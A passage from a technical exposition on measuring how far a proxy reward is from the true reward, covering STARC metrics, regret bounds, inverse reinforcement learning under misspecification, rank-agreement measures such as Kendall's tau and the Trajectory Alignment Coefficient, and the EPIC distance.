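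The third step measures the distance between the two normalised rewards, using a norm or any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm. Skalse and Abate use half the Euclidean distance, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. This equals sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between the canonicalised rewards. The distance is 0.43 for both P and Q.

### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues ask for two properties of a distance between rewards. A distance δ is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₀ and R₁ and all policies π₁ and π₂ with J₁(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁),

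J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₀ − min J₀) · δ(R₀, R₁)

The maximum and minimum are taken over all policies. If the distance is small, switching policies without lowering the proxy return can lose only a small share of the available true return.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₀ and R₁, some pair of policies with J₁(π₂) ≥ J₁(π₁) satisfies

J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₀ − min J₀) · δ(R₀, R₁)

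and if, in addition, any two trivial rewards have distance 0. A large distance then guarantees that some acceptable switch loses a lot.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A distance of 0 between all rewards is complete, since it never places a proxy far from the true reward. A distance of 1 between any two rewards that rank policies differently is sound with U = 1, but it is the same for a nearly perfect proxy as for a terrible one.

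Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric has both properties. The proof of soundness has four steps:

1. If no entry of two reward functions differs by more than ε, then no policy's return differs by more than ε/(1 − γ), because the discounts 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ).
2. On a space with finitely many dimensions, all norms agree up to constant factors. The distance between two normalised rewards therefore limits how far apart they can put any policy's return, say to Kδ for some constant K.
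3. Switching to a policy with at least as high a proxy return can then lose at most 2Kδ. In the worst case, the proxy underrates the old policy by Kδ and overrates the new one by Kδ.
4. Undoing the normalisation multiplies this by the size of the canonicalised true reward, which is at most a constant times the range of the true return.

The proof of completeness first shows that a large STARC distance implies a large angle between the normalised rewards. Some canonicalisations produce vectors that aren't parallel to the polytope, so the proof then projects them, which can shrink the angle only by a limited factor. The rest of the proof is the ball argument, in which two opposite points have equal proxy return but differ in true return by an amount that grows with the angle. If the proxy is trivial, every policy has the same proxy return, so even switching from the best policy to the worst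 under the true reward doesn't lower it.

Any two sound and complete distances δ₁ and δ₂ agree up to constant factors, so if one is small, the other is too. The worst-case regret divided by the range of the true return is at least L₁δ₁ and at most U₂δ₂, so δ₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁) · δ₂. Swapping the two distances gives a bound on δ₂ in terms of δ₁.

### How much the theorems settle

Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have given "essentially a complete answer" to how one should measure the distance between rewards. This is right for the question of when regret vanishes as a designer improves a proxy. In a fixed environment, the worst-case regret of a series of proxies, as a share of the available return, shrinks to zero exactly when their distance from the true reward does, whichever sound and complete distance the designer uses. Other researchers have nevertheless since proposed distances with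 weaker guarantees. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), for example, bounds the regret only for optimal policies.

For a single proxy, the size of the constants matters, but the theorems only prove that constants exist. We can derive some explicit values from the sine bounds. The range of the true return is between ‖MR₀‖ · B and ‖MR₀‖ · D. Dividing the sine bounds by this range shows that the distance sin(θ/2) is sound with U = 2D/B and complete with L = B/D, and the same constants also work for angles above 90 degrees. Both constants depend on how elongated the polytope is. In the running example, D/B is 9.06, so U is about 18. For P and Q, this guarantees only that a switch loses at most 7.8 times the range of the true return, which is true of any switch.

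This value of U is not needlessly conservative. Suppose the true reward depends only on situation B, with advantages (0, 1), so that the true return ranges from 0 to 0.1. A proxy with advantages (−1/9, 1) is only 6.3 degrees away. Always taking action 1 and always taking action 2 both have a proxy return of 0, but their true returns are 0.1 and 0. Switching from always taking action 1 to always taking action 2 therefore loses the full 0.1 of true return without changing the proxy return.

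More realistic environments can be far more elongated. If a system faces one situation almost all the time and another once in a million times, with two actions in each, D/B is about a million. With a million equally likely situations, D/B is 1,000. Discounting has a similar effect on states that the system can only reach late. A seemingly small angle may therefore guarantee nothing about the share of return lost.

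The choice of STARC metric also matters more than the uniqueness result suggests. In the running example, we can multiply each advantage by the probability of its situation before measuring the angle. This changes only the norms, so the result is still a STARC metric. The true reward becomes (0.9, 0.1), P becomes (−0.09, 0.1) and Q becomes (0.9, −0.01).

| Proxy | Plain angle | Plain distance | Weighted angle | Weighted distance | Worst-case regret |
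|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50.7° | 0.43 | 125.6° | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Q | 50.7° | 0.43 | 7.0° | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The plain distance is the same for both proxies, while the weighted distance correctly separates them. For Q, the two distances differ by a factor of seven, which the uniqueness result allows. The weighting turns the rectangle into a square, for which D/B is only √2. The bounds for Q then become 0.110 and 0.156, and P is guaranteed to have a pair that loses at least 0.906.

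P and Q also show that worst-case regret need not be proportional to the angle between the projected rewards, so Skalse and colleagues' remark that it should be is too strong.

A good choice of weights exists for every finite environment. Fritz John proved in 1948 that one can stretch and squeeze any convex body until its diameter is at most n times that of the largest ball inside it, where n is the number of dimensions. For a task with 20 states and 4 actions, n is at most 60, so some weighted STARC metric is sound with U = 120. This general guarantee rules out a total loss only when the angle is below about one degree. A particular environment may allow a much better constant, but finding the right weights requires knowing the shape of its polytope.

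### Worst pairs and infinite environments

Another limitation is the definition of regret. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker criterion might allow more permissive distances. Such a criterion could accept the proxy with advantages (0.1, 1), which is harmless when fully optimised. It must score badly under a complete distance because its worst pair of policies loses 0.81. That caution is unnecessary if the designer computes the exact optimum in a small task, because only that policy matters.

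The proofs also assume finitely many states and actions. The method needs this assumption because it repeatedly bounds one norm by a constant multiple of another, and such a constant may not exist in infinitely many dimensions. In the example with equally likely situations, D/B is the square root of the number of situations, so it grows without limit as that number increases, and the guarantee weakens. Skalse and colleagues note that one can still compute STARC metrics in continuous environments, but their theorems don't apply there. They list three open tasks: extending the theorems to continuous environments, finding out which STARC metrics work best, and covering settings outside the standard single-agent model. They consider settings with several agents especially interesting.

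### Inferring a reward from behaviour

A regret bound is useful only to someone who can show that the proxy is close to the true reward. Inverse reinforcement learning can produce a proxy by inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) used the distance sin(θ/2) to study how far the inferred reward can be from the true one.

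Any such inference needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a person's reward function determines what they do. The simplest model is that people behave optimally. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, people make mistakes but are more likely to choose better actions. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the best return achievable after that action and β controls how consistently the person picks good actions. In a third common model, people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness.

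The last two models lead to a distance of zero when they are exactly right. The algorithm can't tell apart rewards that differ only by shaping or redistribution, but those rewards rank policies identically. The optimality model does worse even when it is right. Someone with advantages (1, 1) and someone with advantages (0.1, 1) both take action 1 everywhere, so we can't tell from their behaviour which reward each has.

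In practice every behavioural model is wrong to some degree. Suppose a person with true reward R₀ behaves according to a model g, but the algorithm assumes a model f. The algorithm then returns a reward Rₕ that would produce the observed behaviour under f, so f(Rₕ) = g(R₀). Skalse and Abate's main requirement for f to be ε-robust to this mistake is that the distance between Rₕ and R₀ never exceeds ε.

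Skalse and Abate show that the Boltzmann-rational and randomness-bonus models tolerate a mistake exactly when the person behaves as the model f would predict for a slightly altered reward. Apart from changes that preserve the ranking of policies, the alteration can have length at most ‖c(R₀)‖ · sin(2 arcsin ε). Since ε is sin(θ/2), this is the length of the canonicalised reward times sin θ, the same factor as in the regret bounds. The 2024 paper has ε/2 in place of ε in this formula, and their longer paper corrects it.

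The condition is hard to interpret directly, so the paper also examines particular mistakes. Some are harmless. For example, assuming the wrong β causes no error because it only rescales the inferred reward. Other mistakes can have very large effects even when they are tiny.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In the running example, a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and advantages (0.01, 0.01) takes action 1 with probability 0.5025. With advantages (−0.01, −0.01), the probability would be 0.4975. An observer could easily confuse the two, although the rewards rank all policies in opposite order and so have the maximum distance of 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every behavioural model that depends continuously on the reward has this problem.

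Excluding very short reward vectors doesn't help, since shaping can lengthen any reward vector without affecting behaviour. We could instead require a minimum length for the projected reward, which would exclude people who are almost indifferent between all policies, but very consistent people would still be a problem. For example, if action 1's advantages in two situations are either (10, 100) or (100, 10), action 1 is more than 99.99% likely in each situation, yet the two rewards are 78.6 degrees apart.

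**A slightly wrong discount factor.** Imagine a person who can go straight to a goal or stop on the way. We add 900 to the reward for reaching the stop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for continuing from there to the goal. If the person's discount factor is 0.9, the later penalty counts as 900 and the changes cancel, so the person's behaviour stays the same. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, so the changes make the route with the stop worse by 10. Reversing both changes makes it better by 10. The person behaves the same way in both cases, so an algorithm that assumes 0.91 can't determine from that behaviour which route the person's reward favours at 0.91. Large enough changes have the same effect however small the difference between the discount factors.

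An algorithm can miscalculate average rewards if its model of the environment is slightly wrong, even about only one action in one state. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, each with probability 0.5, and the person's reward is 500 for the first and −500 for the second. The average reward is 0, and it would still be 0 with the signs reversed. If the algorithm's model assigns the first outcome a probability of 0.51, the algorithm calculates an average of 10 for the original rewards and −10 for the reversed ones.

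In both of these last cases, Skalse and Abate prove that the model isn't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Two rewards at the maximum distance of 1 can explain the same behaviour, so any reward the algorithm infers must be at least 0.5 from one of them. By their definition, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees and a right angle to 0.71, so they overstate when they call 0.5 nearly orthogonal. Still, 60 degrees is larger than the angle at which P can lose 99% of the available return.

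The problem also affects correct models if the reward is later used in a different environment. Skalse and Abate's longer paper shows that behaviour observed under one set of transition probabilities, or one discount factor, is always compatible with rewards that are as far apart as possible under another.

These are worst-case results, and the examples depend on large rewards and penalties that almost exactly cancel. Few people probably have preferences like that, so it seems reasonable to rule out such rewards in advance. Skalse and Abate find that this sometimes works. Requiring rewards to depend only on the state and the action prevents redistribution over next states, and requiring each reward function to give reward for only one transition prevents shaping. But the true reward has to satisfy the restriction too, and a function that rewards a single transition is too simple to describe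 most human preferences.

Even then, the Boltzmann-rational model recovers the exact ranking of policies only if the mistake about the environment has the same effect on behaviour as a change in β. Skalse and Abate recommend evaluating inferred rewards carefully, combining observed behaviour with other sources of data, and using optimisation methods that allow for errors in the reward. They also suggest requiring only that the inferred reward be close to the true one with high probability, which would need an assumption about which true rewards are likely.

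## The share of policy pairs ranked in opposite order

Computing the angle between two rewards requires both of them as vectors, but the true reward is usually unknown. People can often still judge which of two behaviours is better, so a natural way to score a proxy is to count how often it disagrees with those judgements.

Suppose we draw two policies independently from some distribution over policies. The pair is discordant if the policy with the higher true return has the lower proxy return, and concordant if both returns rank the pair the same way. The discordant share is the probability of drawing a discordant pair. Kendall's tau, a standard statistic for the agreement between two rankings, is the probability of a concordant pair minus the probability of a discordant one. If there are no ties, this gives:

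τ = 1 − 2 × (discordant share)

A τ of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and a τ of −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

Any non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward reverses some pairs, and the share measures how common those reversals are. Unlike the angle, it depends on which policies we compare. In the running example, if the candidate policies differ only in situation B, proxy P reverses no pairs and proxy Q reverses all of them. If they differ only in situation A, P reverses every pair and Q reverses none. The share therefore means little unless we also know the distribution of policies used to compute it.

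### When the angle determines the share

Let d be the difference between two policies' occupancy measures, and let MR₀ and MR₁ be the projected true and proxy rewards. The true return rises along d if d · MR₀ is positive, and the proxy return rises if d · MR₁ is positive. Only the part of d that lies in the plane of MR₀ and MR₁ affects these signs.

Now assume that d is equally likely to point in any direction parallel to the polytope. Its part in the plane is then equally likely to point in any direction within the plane. One line, at right angles to the projected true reward, separates the directions that raise the true return from those that lower it. Another line does the same for the proxy. The two lines cross at the angle θ, and the signs disagree in two opposite wedges between them, each θ wide. Together the wedges cover 2θ out of 360 degrees, so

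discordant share = θ / 180°

The same fact is useful for searching large collections of vectors. *Foundations of Vector Retrieval* (2024) describes a method that records only which side of a random plane each vector lies on. Two vectors fall on different sides with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them in radians.

If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, a closely related formula gives Kendall's τ as (2/π) · arcsin ρ. In *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, Hansen and Luo (2023) trace the formula to a 1909 paper by Greiner and an equivalent 1899 statement by Sheppard. They note that it holds for all elliptical distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution and many with heavier tails.

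If the true return and the proxy return vary across policies in this way, substituting τ = 1 − 2 × (discordant share) gives:

discordant share = arccos(ρ) / 180°

When policies vary equally in all directions, ρ is the cosine of the projected angle and the two formulas agree. But ρ can be very different from cos θ when policies vary more in some directions than others.

### One angle, two very different shares

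Both P and Q lie 50.7 degrees from the true reward, so the angle formula gives a share of 28% for each. That share is correct if we draw policies uniformly from the largest disc inside the rectangle. But in that disc, the probability q of taking action 1 in situation B ranges from 0 to 1, while the corresponding probability p in situation A stays between 0.44 and 0.56. It seems more natural to draw p and q independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

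Let x be the difference in p between two policies, and y the difference in q. Up to positive factors, which don't affect signs, the returns differ by

- true return: 9x + y
- return under P: −0.9x + y
- return under Q: 90x − y

Swapping the two policies changes every sign, so we can assume that x is positive. P then reverses the pair if y lies between −9x and 0.9x, and Q reverses it if y is below −9x or above 90x. Since y is equally likely to be positive or negative, the only other thing we need is F(k), the probability that |y| is less than k|x|. The sizes |x| and |y| both have density 2(1 − t) between 0 and 1. Integrating gives, for k up to 1,

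F(k) = 2k/3 − k²/6

and F(k) = 1 − F(1/k) for larger k. The shares are then

- P: ½ · F(9) + ½ · F(0.9) = ½ · (0.928 + 0.465) = 0.696
- Q: ½ · [1 − F(9)] + ½ · [1 − F(90)] = ½ · (0.072 + 0.007) = 0.040

P reverses about 70% of pairs and Q about 4%, because P is wrong about the more common situation.

Greiner's formula comes very close to these figures. The correlation between true and proxy return is −0.583 for P and 0.993 for Q, from which the formula gives shares of 69.8% and 3.9%. The corresponding angles are 125.6 and 7.0 degrees, the same as when we weighted each advantage by the probability of its situation. The returns here aren't normally distributed, but Hansen and Luo found that the formula also works well in a similar case built from uniform random numbers. They caution that it can be far off for specially constructed distributions.

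Comparing only the four deterministic policies gives yet another result:

| Policies compared | Share reversed by P | Share reversed by Q |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the largest disc | 28% | 28% |
| p and q uniform between 0 and 1 | 70% | 4% |
| The four deterministic policies | 50% (3 of 6 pairs) | 33% (2 of 6 pairs) |

### A 2% share and a total loss

The discordant share counts reversals but ignores their size, and full optimisation may lead to the policy whose value the proxy gets most wrong. For example, a task may have one state and 100 actions. Actions 1 to 99 have true values of 0.01 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and action 100 has a true value of 0. The proxy matches the true values of the first 99 actions but gives action 100 a value of 1.

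Action 100 has the lowest true value, but the proxy ranks it above the other 99 actions. The proxy ranks every other pair correctly, so it reverses only 99 of 4,950 pairs, or 2%, and τ is 0.96. Fully optimising the proxy still selects action 100, and so loses the whole difference between the highest and lowest true return.

The angle doesn't reveal the problem either. With a single state, the projection subtracts the average reward from every entry. Both projected vectors then have a squared length of 8.33 and their dot product is 7.84, so the cosine is 0.94 and the angle about 20 degrees. Adding more actions makes both measures look better. With n actions arranged in the same way, the share is 2/n and the angle is roughly √(12/n) radians. With 10,000 actions, the proxy reverses only 0.02% of pairs and lies 2 degrees from the true reward, but its optimum is still the worst action. (The sine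 bound still holds, but the projected true reward grows as the angle shrinks, so the bound never rules out a total loss.)

Even a small share of reversed pairs guarantees little when there are many policies to choose from. Suppose we use the proxy to pick the best of n policies, and there are no ties. Every policy that is truly better than the chosen one forms a reversed pair with it, so if the proxy reverses a share s of all pairs, at most s · n(n − 1)/2 policies can be better. With a share of 2%, at most three of 20 policies can be better than the chosen one, but with 100 policies, all 99 others could be. A language model chooses among so many possible responses that no realistic accuracy on test pairs could give a useful guarantee of this kind.

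In a fixed environment, the share can still be informative if it is measured over randomising policies. If some of these policies are drawn uniformly from a ball inside the polytope, the fraction of pairs within the ball that are ranked in opposite order is proportional to the angle θ. The overall share can then approach zero only if θ does, in which case worst-case regret also approaches zero. However, the bound on regret implied by any particular small share may be too weak to be useful.

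### Assumptions that restore a bound

Limiting the size of reversals is enough to bound regret. Suppose the proxy never reverses or ties two policies whose true returns differ by more than ε. The policy it ranks highest then loses at most ε in true return, however many smaller reversals there are, because the proxy must have reversed or tied that policy and any truly better one. In the 100-action example, ε is 0.99.

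The regret of the top-ranked policy can be bounded by looking at only one pair, that policy and the truly best one. Ariq and Ahmad (2026) show this in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, which studies learned simulators that predict a policy's return without running it in the real environment. The predicted return is the proxy return, and regret is at most the error in the predicted difference between the two policies. The top-ranked policy's predicted return is at least as high as the best policy's, so the best policy can be better only by as much as the predicted difference is wrong. An error that shifts both predictions equally has no effect. Nobody knows in advance which policy is truly best, so using this bound requires limiting the error for every candidate that might be.

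Ariq and Ahmad tested 45 policies in each of two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. Kendall's tau between predicted and real returns was 0.962 for the cheetah and 0.800 for the walker, or discordant shares of about 2% and 10%. They then repeatedly drew random pools of policies and selected the policy with the highest predicted return from each. As the pool size grew from 8 to 32, the normalised regret fell from 0.0011 to 0.0001 for the cheetah but rose from 0.047 to 0.083 for the walker. A larger pool is more likely to contain a better policy, but also more likely to contain one whose return the simulator badly overestimates. The pools all came from the same 45 policies, so these results don't show how often either pattern would occur with new ones.

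They also took ten policies per task and trained them further against the fixed simulator. Real returns fell by an average of 22 points for the cheetah and 29 for the walker, where the original policies had spanned 75 and 147 points. Predicted returns didn't rise on average either, so this isn't a clear case of policies exploiting errors in the simulator. But it does show that further optimisation can lower real returns even when predicted and real returns agree well on existing policies.

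Another option is to limit how far the policy can move. In the 100-action example, suppose the policy starts by choosing uniformly at random, and optimisation can multiply the probability of any action by at most 10. The policy that maximises the proxy then chooses uniformly among actions 91 to 100 and has a true return of 0.855. The best policy under the same limit uses actions 90 to 99 and has a true return of 0.945, so the loss is only 0.09. More generally, if the limit is a factor C that divides 100, the loss is (C − 1)/100.

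Best-of-n sampling, a simple way to optimise a language model's output, has a limit of this kind. It draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so no response can become more than n times as likely as before. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to compare it with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that has no such fixed limit. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs generally correlated more strongly with regret under best-of-n sampling than under PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different regret.

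### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Developers of language models usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the fraction of test examples in which it scores the preferred response above every alternative. With one alternative per example and no ties, this is one minus the discordant share on the test pairs, so, like that share, it depends on the choice of pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, the reward model scores only responses that the current policy produces. If these differ substantially from the responses in a benchmark, the measured accuracy may be misleading.

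Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, argue that ranking accuracy has a further flaw, because it treats all reversals as equally harmful. They analyse policy gradient methods, the standard way to train language models by reinforcement learning. Their model has a single prompt and a finite set of responses. Each response y has a score, and a higher score makes the response more likely. In the simplest case, training changes the score at the rate

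π(y) · [r(y) − average reward]

where π(y) is the current probability of the response and r(y) is its proxy reward. Responses with above-average reward gain score, and common responses change fastest.

An error is harmful if the proxy ranks a bad response above the best one, because training may then end at the bad response. A smaller overestimate can also do harm if the bad response is more common than the best one and has an above-average proxy reward, because the policy may first concentrate on it and take a long time to move away.

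Other errors are usually benign. If a response's proxy reward is wrong but below the initial average, training generally doesn't make that response more likely, which matters mainly if it was the best response. An error about a very rare response also has little effect on training.

Training on a proxy that reverses some pairs can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and three others have −1. The policy initially gives the best response a probability of 5% and the mediocre one 50%. Training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, where progress stalls. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves directly to the best one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough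 at the start.

The result about rare responses covers only a limited amount of training, because the initial probability below which the proof guarantees a negligible effect shrinks exponentially with training time. In the 100-action example, action 100 might do no harm early on if it starts out very rare, but it would still have the highest proxy reward. Whether an error is benign therefore depends on the starting policy and the length of training as well as on the error itself.

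To test how well accuracy predicts the outcome of training, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. These are the changes in true reward for three of the language models and four of the reward models:

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
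| OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | +0.376 | +0.236 | +2.187 |
| GRM-3B | 85.0% | +0.457 | +0.218 | +2.257 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | −1.945 | +0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | +0.403 | +0.275 | +2.011 |

Of the 13 reward models, InternLM2 improved OLMo the most but severely damaged Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen. Its accuracy is the same for all three models because the test pairs are the same. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 but worked well for all three. When a GPT model compared responses from before and after training with InternLM2, it preferred the trained OLMo in 62.8% of cases but the trained Llama-3.2-1B in only 0.9%, so the damage isn't just a quirk of ArmoRM.

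Shang and colleagues also propose a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking mistake if every dispreferred response scores below the average for the starting model's own responses. It usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. It also fails to identify the worst case in the table, InternLM2 with Llama-3.2-1B. InternLM2's harm-aware accuracy there is 85.0%, higher than the 82.2% of a Skywork reward model that raised the true reward by 0.362.

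Their theory also has implications for partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two formatting instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only responses that followed both taught the model both instructions in about half of the runs and neither in the rest.

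### Measuring agreement with people's preferences

Comparisons by people make it possible to estimate rank agreement without knowing the true reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, introduced the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. A person ranks a set of trajectories, which are records of behaviour, or probability distributions over them. The coefficient is a version of Kendall's tau that adjusts for ties:

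(N₊ − N₋) / √[(N₊ + N₋ + T₁)(N₊ + N₋ + T₂)]

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T₁ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and T₂ is the number that tie only in the person's judgement.

Their example is a self-driving car with a reward of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Driving with a 10% risk of a crash has an average reward of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, although most people would prefer the car to stay parked. This is the only reversal among the six pairs of policies, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. But if the car can't drive more safely than this, that one reversal determines whether it drives or stays parked.

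The result depends on which trajectories people compare, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend a diverse sample, which they generate by partly training agents on different rewards. In a small grid-world task, coefficients based on 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those based on 1,200. They also asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for this task. Participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The reference ranking came from the task's performance measure, so the study didn't test how well the coefficient works with inconsistent human judgements.

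In a follow-up study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked another 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not. The standard errors are large, at 18 and 20 percentage points, because one group had only six designers and the other five.

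The follow-up also turns the coefficient into a training objective for reward models, called Soft-TAC. It applies a smooth S-shaped function to the difference in predicted return between each pair of trajectories, so small changes in the reward model can improve the score gradually. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, agents trained on a Soft-TAC reward averaged laps of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 seconds for the standard training objective. The standard objective put great weight on pairs that the reward model couldn't fit, and these cancelled out much of the useful signal. Soft-TAC gives such pairs little weight because the function is nearly flat for large differences. This protects against mistaken labels, but it can also discard correct labels that reveal a serious error in the reward, such as the error about action 100 in the earlier example.

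*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) tested whether the coefficient predicts which agents the source of the preferences will favour after training. With up to 400 preferences, the prediction became reliable only once the dataset was large enough. The paper notes that nobody has proved that a reward with better agreement also trains agents that people prefer. A variation on the 100-action example rules out a general proof. Suppose a second proxy ranks every action correctly except 20 in the middle, whose order it reverses. It reverses 190 pairs, or 3.8%, but its optimum is still the best action, so optimizing it loses no true reward. The proxy that overrates action 100 reverses only 2% of pairs, yet optimizing it loses all the true reward. That proxy would also get a perfect score on any sample of comparisons that left out action 100.

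## Measuring the distance in practice

The angle between two rewards is easy to calculate when both are short lists of numbers and we know the transition probabilities. In most environments we have neither. A robot simulator, for example, has infinitely many states, and a researcher can only run it and record transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The proxy reward for a transition is usually easy to compute. The true reward is available in tests where the researcher has written it down beforehand. Otherwise someone has to judge each transition, which takes time and money.

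### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a way to compare rewards from samples, without training a policy. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It starts by removing potential shaping from each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

S, S′ and A are states and actions that the researcher draws independently at random. Suppose shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Apart from terms in the mean potential, the average of γR(s′, A, S′) then falls by γΦ(s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) falls by Φ(s), which cancels the shaping. The mean-potential terms cancel each other because S and S′ have the same distribution.

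EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonicalised rewards over a sample of transitions and converts it into the Pearson distance:

distance = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

Scaling a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the correlation ρ. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. If we treat ρ as the cosine of an angle θ, the distance equals sin(θ/2).

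The transition probabilities don't appear in the formula for C(R), but they can still affect the result through the distribution of the sample, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. In the running example, canonicalisation with random actions subtracts the average reward in each situation, just as the projection does. With equal weight on all four combinations of situation and action, the distance from the true reward is again 0.43 for both P and Q. We can also avoid choosing weights by hand and collect the sample by running a random policy. Then 90% of the sample comes from situation A, and the distance becomes 0.70 for P and 0.18 for Q.

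In their main experiments, Gleave and colleagues used 32,768 transitions for the correlation and 32,768 state–action pairs for the averages. Combining every transition with every state–action pair takes about a billion reward evaluations. In a task where a point moves along a line, 25 comparisons took just under two hours. A faster version with 4,096 of each took 17 seconds, and its 95% confidence intervals were at most 0.023 wide.

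Even the quick version needs 17 million reward evaluations, far too many for human judges. Gleave and colleagues suggest querying the true reward a limited number of times and fitting a stand-in to the answers. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so a proxy's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the true reward. This saves money when there are many proxies to compare, but someone still has to establish how close the stand-in is to the true reward.

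### What an EPIC distance guarantees

Let π₀ be an optimal policy for the true reward R₀, and π₁ an optimal policy for the proxy R₁. Gleave and colleagues prove that

J₀(π₀) − J₀(π₁) ≤ 16K · ‖R₀‖ · (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

where ‖R₀‖ is the size of the true reward. The constant K measures how well the sample covers the behaviour of the two optimal policies. At every time step, neither policy may make any transition more than K times as likely as it is in the coverage distribution.

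The bound is loose. K is at least 1, so once the distance exceeds 1/16 (an angle of about 7 degrees), the bound allows a loss of more than ‖R₀‖/(1 − γ). With uniform coverage, the general guarantee is only that K is at most |S|²|A|, which is 4,096 for 32 states and 4 actions.

K can also be huge without anyone noticing. Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They built a reward called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near a remote spot, where it pays more than the goal does. These are its estimated distances from the true reward:

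| Policy that generated the sample | EPIC distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.017 | 2° |
| Expert | 0.00005 | less than 0.01° |
| Mixture of the two | 0.397 | 47° |

Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. On the random policy's sample, a reward learned by regression was farther from the true reward than Mirage was, at a distance of 0.036, but agents trained on it reached −5.5. As with the error about action 100 in the previous section, the measured distance doesn't reflect Mirage's error if the sample leaves out the transitions where it occurs. Gleave and colleagues recommend sampling as broadly as possible among plausible transitions.

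### The size of the reward and the range of the return

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound on regret is relative to the size of the true reward rather than the range of the true return. The size can be very large even when the range is small.

The gap arises because EPIC removes shaping but not redistribution over next states. Suppose each of two actions leads to heads or tails with equal probability. Both rewards give action 2 zero either way. For action 1, the true reward gives 101 for heads and −99 for tails, an average of 1, while the proxy gives 99 and −101, an average of −1. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite order, so optimising the proxy loses the full achievable return of 1. But their values for each outcome are close, so their correlation is 0.9999 and the EPIC distance is only 0.007.

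This doesn't contradict the bound. The root mean square of the true reward is about 71 and K is 2, so the bound allows a loss of 16 even without any later steps. Skalse and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that EPIC isn't sound in any environment. They also show that it isn't complete, because two rewards can have a positive EPIC distance even though they rank policies identically in every environment.

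The same example shows the advantage of leaving the dynamics out of EPIC. If action 1 always led to heads, its true reward would be 101 and its proxy reward 99, and it would be better than action 2 under both. A distance that averages over next states using today's probabilities would not reflect this agreement. Skalse and colleagues prove that a bound like EPIC's holds for any pair of policies, with one constant for all transition probabilities and starting distributions. A STARC distance must be recomputed for each environment.

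A distance measured in one setting can help predict how well a learned reward will work in another. Gleave and colleagues trained agents in a second maze with the wall in a different place. Two learned rewards that were close to the true reward in the original maze also produced good agents in the new one, with true returns of −6.3 and −5.0. Two that were far from it produced bad agents, with true returns of −22.7 and −29.0.

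### DARD

EPIC has a practical problem with learned rewards. Because it draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates transitions that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has never encountered such transitions in training, so its values for them may be arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore proposed DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance:

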